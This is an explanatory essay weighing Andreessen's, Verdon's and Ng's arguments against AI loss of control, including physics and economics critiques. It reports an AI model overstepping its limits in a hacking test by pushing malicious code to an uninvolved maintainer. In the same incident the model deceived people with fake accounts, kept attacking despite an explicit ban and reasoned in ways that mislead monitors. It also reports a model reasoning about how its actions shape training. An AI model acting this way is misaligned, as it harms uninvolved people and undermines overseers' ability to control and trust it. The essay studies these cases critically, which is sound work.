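# Techno-optimists and accelerationists on why AI loss of control will not happen

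## What loss of control means and who denies it

Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot promptly stop or correct them. It may be temporary or permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it among four systemic risks that developers must assess, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Several well-known technologists, including the investor Marc Andreessen, the physicist Guillaume Verdon and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, nevertheless hold that it will not happen or that it is too remote to plan for. They start from different premises and do not all deny the same thing.

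### From a wiped database to extinction

"Loss of control" can refer to a wide range of events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public sources, quotes a policy practitioner who said the term remains "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. Older writing on AI safety described a single threshold, where people either keep control of a sufficiently capable system or lose it, and losing it means catastrophe. Newer work treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

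Official definitions sit at different points along that range. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two that came out of wide consultation. Under the EU Code, people have lost control once they can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, uses a much stricter definition, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues mention an incident that falls between the two, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, with little human input.) This was arguably loss of control under the Code's definition but not under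 the panel's, because control was easy to regain.

People tend to conflate three outcomes in public debate: a contained episode, a lasting loss of control, and human extinction. The database case was a contained episode, since the agent did real damage but people could stop it. Loss of control is lasting when people cannot stop the system, or can stop it only with ruinous losses. It need not lead to extinction, because people could live for a very long time alongside systems they can no longer correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the marginalisation of humanity next to its extinction among the outcomes that some experts take seriously. "Existential risk" includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

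Extinction is a minority of the cases even in the literature concerned with it. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The other eight involve failures of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics, a large war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. Even four in 12 may be too high a share, because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate. From these cases they drew a scale with three levels: "deviation", for harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment; "bounded" loss of control, for great damage that people can still contain; and "strict" loss of control, for damage that is maximal and permanent. They left out scenarios in which humanity survives but is disempowered, because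 they considered these too uncertain.

Loss of control can also happen without a takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both a passive form, in which people cede control to AI systems, and an active form, in which the systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. The optimists argue mostly about the active form.

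Many of the famous denials seem to cover only part of this range. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave AI doomsday a "0% chance" in September 2026, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). That month, Ng called existential risk "much more science fiction than science". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen rejected the idea that AI will "decide to literally kill humanity". A reader could agree with all three remarks and still expect agents to wipe databases or cause much worse harm.

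Reporters also conflate extinction with loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, writes that EU law already names the risk Ng "calls fiction", but the passage she cites concerns unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves, not extinction. Andreessen and Ng do have arguments that apply to loss of control more broadly, but their quotable lines are mostly about extinction.

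### The argument the optimists reject

The case for taking a lasting loss of control seriously has four steps, none of which requires the machine to be alive, conscious or hostile. An ordinary example illustrates most of the argument. Suppose a dental practice has an AI agent manage its appointments and tells it to minimize empty slots. The agent can read the calendar, message patients and use the practice's email account.

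**Developers train capable agents to reach goals.** Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and on long tasks that means reaching the result despite obstacles. This produces goal-directed behaviour, which means that the system keeps steering towards an outcome and adapts when blocked, whatever it feels or is made of. A dental practice, for example, pays for an agent that tries e-mail when a patient ignores a text message, and then offers the slot to the next person on the waiting list.

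**The goal may differ from the one people intended.** The dentist wants patients in pain to come in soon and the chairs not to stand idle, but the instruction mentions only the chairs. An agent that follows it might book healthy people for check-ups they do not need, or leave the cancellation link out of its reminders. This would be a small failure of alignment, the work of making a system's behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

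The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two routes to such failures. In the first, the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In the second, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

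**Almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to keep its access and avoid being stopped.** Suppose the receptionist is tired of complaints and plans to suspend the agent's e-mail access on Friday. Slots will then go unfilled over the weekend, so an agent trying to minimize empty slots does better if it keeps its access. If it is good at finding plans, it may find one that prevents the suspension, such as leaving the complaints out of its weekly summary. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. Keeping the access is an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with almost any other goal, and the agent would have the same reason to pursue it if the practice had asked for shorter waiting times.

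Uuk and colleagues state the general thesis that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference. An agent that looks only one message ahead has no reason to do these things, and developers can also train a system to accept interruption. The two sides disagree partly about how well that training holds as systems grow more capable.

**A capable enough system could succeed.** The dentist's agent could not, because the receptionist can contain it by changing a password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all hold for a lasting loss of control: the system has capabilities that could defeat human control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities include hiding behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans in complicated settings, and evading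 attempts to regain control, for instance by copying itself to other machines. A system with all of these capabilities that runs cloud servers or part of a power grid would be harder to stop than one with access to a dentist's calendar.

In February 2026 the panel judged that existing systems fell well short. It also noted that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 by December.

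Extinction would also require the system's reach to extend to things people cannot live without, and its goals to be incompatible with human survival. Someone can therefore accept all four steps and still think extinction very unlikely. The panel reports that experts disagree about whether catastrophe is plausible. Those who find it implausible usually dispute the fourth step, arguing that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

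Experiments support parts of the argument but don't settle it. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the outcome. Most of the findings pointed towards the danger but came from artificial set-ups, and the findings on one property, a system's awareness of its own situation, pointed away from it on balance. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which are old by the standards of December 2026.

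### Andreessen, Verdon and Ng

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* 2023). Verdon worked on quantum computing before he founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. He also helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". E/acc is an online movement that wants faster technological and economic growth, including in AI. Ng co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, and runs AI Fund, which builds and backs AI start-ups.

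All three therefore stand to lose if governments slow AI down. This is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't refute them. Andreessen and Ng make a similar charge against the other side, accusing AI companies that warn of disaster of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules serve the established firms they are supposed to restrain. Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer.

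Ng is not part of e/acc, and he bases his view on an engineer's estimate of what the technology can do rather than on the movement's physics. Andreessen is much closer to the movement. 404 Media reported in 2023 that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of its anonymous leaders.

The dispute is older than ChatGPT. In March 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In July 2022 Verdon and "bayeslord", both writing under pseudonyms, posted the notes that set out e/acc's principles. Neither the remark nor the notes drew nearly as much attention as the warnings of spring 2023.

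In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked, among other questions, whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, but the leading laboratories did not pause their training.

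On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, followed with a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it along with Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In ten weeks the main danger in these public warnings had shifted from loss of control to extinction, and the statement did not explain how one might lead to the other. This may partly explain why so many replies since then have addressed only extinction.

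Andreessen's first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared a week later, on 6 June 2023. The first risk it discusses is that AI will kill us all. His second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, followed on 16 October. It adopted an older term, techno-optimism, for the belief that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that nobody should slow them.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned on the 8th with a public warning, and on the 12th the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Ng gave his "science fiction" interview five days later.

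### Three kinds of denial

Some of these men say that loss of control cannot happen, which implies that at least one of the four steps is impossible in principle. Andreessen disputes the first step by arguing that machines have no goals. Such a claim does not become weaker just because AI improves, but one clear case of an AI system working around its operators' attempts to stop it would count heavily against it.

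Ng's argument that dangerous autonomy is far off is a forecast. It is a version of the view that the danger is too distant or too improbable to work on, and someone who holds this view can accept that all four steps might come true one day. Such a forecast needs checking as the years pass, and it also assumes that work on a remedy can start later and still finish in time. A danger twenty years away deserves work today if the remedy takes twenty years to build, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that managing loss of control could take substantial advance preparation.

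The remaining position is that people should not try to prevent loss of control by slowing AI down. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a line 404 Media quoted, and the e/acc argument from physics and markets leads to much the same advice. This position does not require denying the danger, since a person could accept every step of the case for loss of control and still think that delay would do more harm than good, or that faster progress is the better protection. Experiments on how agents behave cannot alone settle whether to slow down, because the answer also depends on how much harm a delay would do, who would enforce it and whether anyone would use the time well. Andreessen also claims that loss of control is impossible, which makes his case look simpler than it is. If there were no danger, any lives lost to delay would be lost for nothing,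 but even a small danger would have to be weighed against them.

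## Andreessen's argument that machines have no goals

A few weeks after writing *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen* (2023). The essay, roughly 7,000 words long, answers five fears, most of them about jobs, inequality, speech and crime. In the only part about machines turning on people, Andreessen flatly denies that AI can decide to kill us, arguing that it cannot want anything.

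### The category error

A category error is the mistake of giving a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Andreessen thinks that people who fear a murderous AI make this mistake. Set out in order, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Living things have wants because evolution primed them to fight for survival.
2. AI did not evolve and is not alive. It is mathematics and code, which people build, own, use and control.
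3. So AI has no wants and no goals.
4. Nothing can decide to kill people unless it wants something.
5. So AI will not decide to kill people, and anyone who expects it to has misunderstood what AI is.

An AI, Andreessen adds, is no more likely to come alive than your toaster.

Andreessen's argument works well against the common view that a computer would fear death or crave power simply because it is clever. Animals that don't care whether they live leave few descendants, so after enough generations nearly every animal resists death. Language models never went through natural selection, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain where the fear or craving would come from.

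Andreessen reasons that machines have no goals because they did not evolve. Evolution does produce wants, but his conclusion follows only if nothing else can produce them, or anything that works like them, and he gives no reason to think so. Training also shapes behaviour, and although nothing in it rewards fear of death, it does reward finishing the task when something gets in the way.

The word "goal" also has two meanings: a felt desire, and goal-directed behaviour, which requires no feeling. A chess program feels nothing about its king, yet it defends the king against every threat it can calculate, and knowing that the program isn't alive doesn't help its opponent. Unlike a toaster, which stays cold if its socket is dead, an agent looks for another route when one is blocked. Andreessen may well be right that AI has no desires, but the case for loss of control depends only on goal-directed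 behaviour.

Andreessen's description of AI as "controlled by people" assumes the point in dispute, which is whether people will keep control. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in his published marginal notes on the essay, objects that language models had already done things nobody planned, such as generating fake court rulings and assertions that they were real.

Jacobs also accuses Andreessen of a bait and switch. Early in the essay, Andreessen says every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Andreessen could reasonably answer that by compassion he means behaviour that helps a child as much as real compassion would. But he would then have to give up his argument about goals, because if compassionate behaviour can deliver the benefits without any feeling behind it, goal-directed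 behaviour can do the harm without any real wanting behind it. Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he complains that Andreessen never gives a reason for ruling it out.

In a passage about censorship, Andreessen predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and says that the rules for how it operates may matter more than anything else ever has. He is worried there about which people get to write those rules, but his forecast also makes loss of control a more pressing concern. A lasting loss of control requires a deployment that gives a system the opportunity, and an AI that runs everything would have that opportunity.

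### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

A defender of Andreessen can accept all this and still doubt that today's systems have goals in any sense worth worrying about. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who scheme and try to survive, so a model that talks about staying alive may only be imitating that writing. And when an agent does something alarming in a test, the tester has usually given it a task and a reason to persist. On this reading, the purpose comes from the people who wrote the instructions. If so, clearer instructions should change the behaviour, which researchers can test.

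The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a case by accident. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations across 122 runs. These actions occurred in ten runs, and 17 of them came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found such actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

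In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted a malicious change to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It invented people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to restore the malicious part, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It stopped only when it used up its text allowance. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

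Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need the instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt also ruled out the intended solution, which made the task look impossible, although similar behaviour appeared in runs with correct instructions. This was at most a brief, contained loss of control. The activity went on for up to three days, but AISI's security team ended every run within about an hour of noticing it. The episode is good evidence that a model can adapt its behaviour when blocked, but it is little evidence of whether an agent would resist a shutdown.

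Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas", so it may simply have misread the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the outside world. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

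With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it kept attacking in three of 25 replays.

Both sides can cite that last figure. An explicit ban stopped the behaviour 22 times out of 25, roughly as one would expect if the model were mostly carrying out its task as it understood it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to finish the assignment rather than pursue an aim of its own. But the three attacks it made despite the ban count against the view that the purpose lies wholly in the instructions. However, the ban appeared in a summary that contained conflicting statements. A real operator would normally put it in the main instructions, where it might have worked better.

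The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. One was that a project with a settings file for an AI coding assistant must belong to a bot, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 bad arguments of this kind, and all of them favoured carrying on. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model complete its task. The pattern matters even if no feeling lies behind it, because someone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would find a harmless explanation there.

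Most of the other models in the replays also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them to find out whether the original incident was a one-off.

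| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
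| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because its outputs mostly cited difficulty as the reason for holding back. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs.

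Such conduct also seems to be rare outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. All four came from hacking tests in which the model had wrongly been told it was offline. Andreessen's defenders can fairly cite that number, but it measures how often the behaviour occurs under present conditions, and he claimed that machines cannot have goals at all.

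### A model that reasoned about its own training

The Mythos 5 case concerns a goal within a single task, but some worries about lasting loss of control involve a system that protects its goals from correction. Andreessen's argument would seem to rule that out, since a machine without goals would have none to protect.

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported a finding that bears on Andreessen's argument, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, they noticed that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action might earn a reward in training and so become more likely later, and it took this into account when choosing what to do. The researchers had not tried to produce the behaviour, and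 the tests did not mention training.

The model seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. A system with bad goals could use the same reasoning to avoid correction during training, then act differently once in use. Højmark and Newman have not shown GLM-5.3 doing that. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training, which fits the view that such behaviour "only reflects training". But people who worry about loss of control say training is where dangerous goals would come from.

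### Do such tests answer Andreessen's questions?

Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI unscientific. He asks those who hold it what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He says the only reply he hears is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

There is now a testable hypothesis, though it is more modest than a prediction of extinction. The hypothesis is that a capable agent with a hard task will sometimes cross its operators' limits when doing so helps it finish, even if it has the information to tell that it shouldn't. AISI tested this and found it true of several models.

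Falsifying the hypothesis is harder. If developers kept testing increasingly capable models in settings the models did not recognise as tests, and the rate of violations stayed near zero, that would be strong evidence against it. Opus 5.5's result might be the start of such evidence. But a good result proves little if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. A researcher who counted every bad result and explained away every good one would deserve Andreessen's complaint. Järviniemi and colleagues at least measured how often each model suspected a test, which gives some idea of how much weight to give a good result.

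Andreessen's question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone still has no well-supported answer. AISI exists to spot such dangers, and it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Researchers can measure violation rates, but nobody has established what rate indicates danger, and no safe experiment can test the claim that AI would cause extinction.

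If Andreessen means that machines show no goal-directed behaviour, AISI's results are strong evidence against him. If he means that they have no goals because they are not alive, no experiment could disprove the claim, which makes it unscientific by his own standard.

Andreessen does grant one danger, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. His remedy is to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. In July, watchful people caught the malicious code, not law enforcement or defensive AI. The remedy also assumes a human wrongdoer. The AISI staff who set the exercise meant no harm to the maintainer, and a law against hacking does little to deter an agent whose operators don't know what it is doing.

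Andreessen wrote the essay before anyone had tested agents like these. His firm re-released a June 2023 interview about it on 5 January 2026, according to the date on a16z Podcast's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). The re-release suggests the firm still stood by the argument, but it came more than six months before the AISI incident.

### What the manifesto adds

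Four months after the essay, Andreessen (2023) turned to the dangers of going without AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He argues that if slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, those deaths are "a form of murder".

Delay can kill, whether or not "murder" is the right word for it, and a regulator who ignores those deaths is leaving out part of the harm. But the number of deaths matters. If, to use made-up numbers, a year's delay led to a million deaths, it would save as many lives as it lost, on average, by cutting the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, since about eight billion people are alive. Someone should then oppose the delay only if they think it would cut the chance by less than that. Andreessen can skip this calculation only if the essay's category-error argument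 holds.

The manifesto does little to support that argument. Andreessen writes that we "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology", but this is part of an attack on "victim mentality", and he states it as a belief he doesn't argue for. He comes closer to an argument when he says that more technology can solve any material problem, citing vaccines and the Green Revolution. Those are impressive precedents, but in each case people could try again after a failure, and a lasting loss of control would take away that chance. The manifesto also describes AI as "literally making sand think", which is hard to square with his comparison of AI to a toaster shortly before.

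### Baptists, bootleggers and cults

Andreessen also explains why so many people disagree with him, using a story economists tell about two groups that wanted alcohol banned in the United States during Prohibition. Baptists sincerely thought it wicked, and bootleggers made money selling it illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites the 2010 banking reform, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them larger.

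He also likens concern about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult. He supports the comparison by inserting AI doom into an encyclopaedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. Enthusiasm for AI fits parts of the definition about as well. He opens his own manifesto by bringing "the good news" and looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff".

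The motive argument came up again in 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed AI doom in remarks that Hong reported under the headline "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to regulate the leading laboratories "regulatory capture".

Employees of AI companies have asked for restraint too, not only chief executives. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of these employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The bootlegger theory does not explain their position well. Some may own shares that would gain from rules against competitors, but pacing could also slow the work that makes those shares valuable. Andreessen would probably count most of them as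 Baptists, who sincerely believe in their cause but may still be wrong.

Andreessen extends the charge to safety researchers, whom he describes as "paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed one of the essay's links to supposed paid critics and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. If a financial interest discredits an opinion, that objection applies more strongly to an investor in AI start-ups and a seller of AI chips than to most academics.

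The AISI replays provide at least some evidence about whether an agent will respect a ban, but nobody's interests do. Regulatory capture is a more serious objection to particular remedies than to the claim that the danger is real. Andreessen writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", so his point would stand even if the danger were real. It would then be a reason to check whether a start-up could afford to comply with each proposed rule, such as compulsory outside testing.

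## The e/acc argument from physics and markets

Verdon announced e/acc in a May 2022 tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, he and bayeslord posted the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a long list of bullet points. Andreessen plays down AI by saying that machines want nothing, whereas Verdon and bayeslord expect machine intelligence to grow enormously and think physics favors it.

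### From sunlight to capitalism

The notes start with the origin of life, which Verdon and bayeslord explain through dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends towards forms that absorb and release that energy well. In their view, life is one of these forms, and it copies itself because more copies use up more energy. They therefore treat evolution as a special case of physics. They see intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, since a creature that can spot patterns finds new resources without waiting for its species to evolve.

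They extend the idea to groups, describing states and companies as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. In their view, markets move those resources towards the groups that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too, an idea they credit to the philosopher Nick Land. They argue that governments cannot steer it well because officials see only part of a chaotic system, rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and can be corrupted at the top. They also argue that central control suppresses the variety a society needs to adapt. So they think people should speed up the process and let markets find uses for each new technology.

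Some of these steps don't need the physics. Many economists think that central planners know too little, and their reasons don't involve dissipative adaptation. But Verdon and bayeslord use the physics to try to turn a preference for markets into a forecast. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

### What the equation compares

The exponential comes from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose a system goes through some sequence of changes and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Then:

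P(sequence) / P(exact reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. The "exact reverse" is the same sequence run backwards, including any outside driving force. A process that releases 20 kT of heat is about 485 million times as likely as its reverse. This is why the cloth on a billiard table slows a ball to a halt but never sets it moving again.

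The equation measures how irreversible a process is, but it doesn't predict which of two processes will happen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system can move to state A, releasing 20 kT of heat, or to state B, releasing 2 kT. Its chance of reaching A in the next hour is one in a million, and its chance of reaching B is one in two. The equation then puts the chance of returning at about two in a quadrillion from A and 7% from B. Both processes satisfy the equation exactly, yet the system is 500,000 times more likely to go to B, which releases a tenth as much heat.

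Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, reports the same objection from an anonymous referee. He also cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which absorbing a lot of energy pushed a chemical system into states that were worse at absorbing it.

England's own theory does compare different outcomes, but heat is only part of it. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derive an expression for how much likelier outcome A is than outcome B:

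ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

- **Ω** counts the microscopic arrangements that would look like that outcome.
- **R** is the chance of going back to the start, which is higher when the barriers in between are low.
- **Ψ** is the average heat released on the way, divided by kT.
- **Φ** accounts for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

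The e/acc argument relies only on Ψ. Perunov and colleagues explicitly decline to predict that the path with the highest Ψ will win, because large fluctuations can cancel its advantage. They also admit that finding R requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, so one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens".

If the first two terms are equal, though, reliably releasing heat does make an outcome more likely. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that can hop left or right over two barriers of equal height. An outside force shakes the left barrier and the state behind it, while keeping the return hop equally hard from both sides. With barriers of 10 kT, the particle is about 150 times more likely to hop left than right at the best moment of each cycle, and hopping left releases heat. They call this arrangement a contrivance.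 Nobody knows how to check whether two possible futures of a civilisation have equal values of Ω and R.

Physicists are still working out how much of life such ideas can explain. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) is closer to Verdon's view. It argues that selection favours the history that dissipates the most energy overall, even if some stages dissipate less. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) supports the opposite emphasis, because it finds that the outcome depends on how readily the system moves between states as well as on entropy production. Neither result implies that humans will survive.

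*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but questions what it can predict. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury takes in roughly as much solar energy as Earth does, but has no life. Dropping nutrients into a black hole the size of a star produces more entropy than bacteria could by eating them. The tree example is open to dispute, because a forest absorbs more light than most bare ground. The black hole example is harder to answer, because it suggests that a universe favouring whatever produces the most entropy would not particularly favour civilisation.

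### Who gets fitter?

Verdon and bayeslord support their case for competition with geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the theorem's simplest form, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Fitness here means the number of copies each individual leaves.

If a population has two equally common types, with fitness 1.0 and 1.2, the average fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The average then rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. If everyone had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and the average would not rise. This is why Verdon and bayeslord want to protect variety.

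But the less fit type doesn't improve. Its fitness stays at 1.0 while its share of the population falls from 50% to about 45% after one generation and 2.5% after 20. Average fitness rises because that type is disappearing. The variance is also nearly gone after 20 generations, so competition uses up variety unless something keeps creating more.

Now suppose the first type is companies run by people and the second is companies run by AI systems. The arithmetic is the same, so people could lose control without any AI attacking them. Investors would only have to keep putting their money into whatever grows faster. In practice, the companies run by people would also adopt AI and might keep up, but Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

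### Successors to humanity

In their notes, Verdon and bayeslord don't promise that people will stay in control. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence and life need not be made of flesh. They expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored", and add that we would not exist if all our ancestor species had feared evolving into something else. Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists.

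By the standards in the notes, a future in which AI systems replaced humans could count as a success, so it is a misreading to cite them as a reason to expect lasting human control.

Their one reassurance is that we needn't worry about "zombie" superintelligences, which think without being conscious, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They don't explain why, and consciousness doesn't appear in Crooks's equation or England's. This matters a lot for their own view, since they want to spread "the light of consciousness" to the stars and an unconscious successor could end it.

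### Verdon's case in the 2023 interview

Verdon sounded much friendlier to humans in December 2023, shortly after Forbes revealed that he was Beff Jezos. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological AI. "We may dilute ourselves," he said, but he expected people to become much more prosperous.

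He declined to give a p(doom), the probability that AI kills all or most people. His reasons were that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic world and that evolution has biased us towards imagining frightening futures. He asks people who expect doom to lay out the chain of events with a probability for each link. He says he usually finds a link that is physically impossible or very unlikely.

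That is a fair request, but chaos is a problem for optimists too. In the same interview Verdon says the laws of physics imply that the future will be "better and grander statistically". It is hard to see how he can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the chance of disaster. He answers that physics is the only prior we have, but Crooks's equation doesn't imply that grander futures are more likely. Chaos also doesn't make all control hopeless. People build flood defences even though nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, and shutting down a misbehaving AI system doesn't require a plan for the whole economy.

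Verdon has a better physical argument against a sudden takeover. After nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter, he thinks building nanobots is much harder than pessimists assume, because any system, however clever, needs many samples from experiments or demanding simulations before it can control matter. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI becomes all-powerful overnight, but it is less reassuring about an AI that works through existing computers and people.

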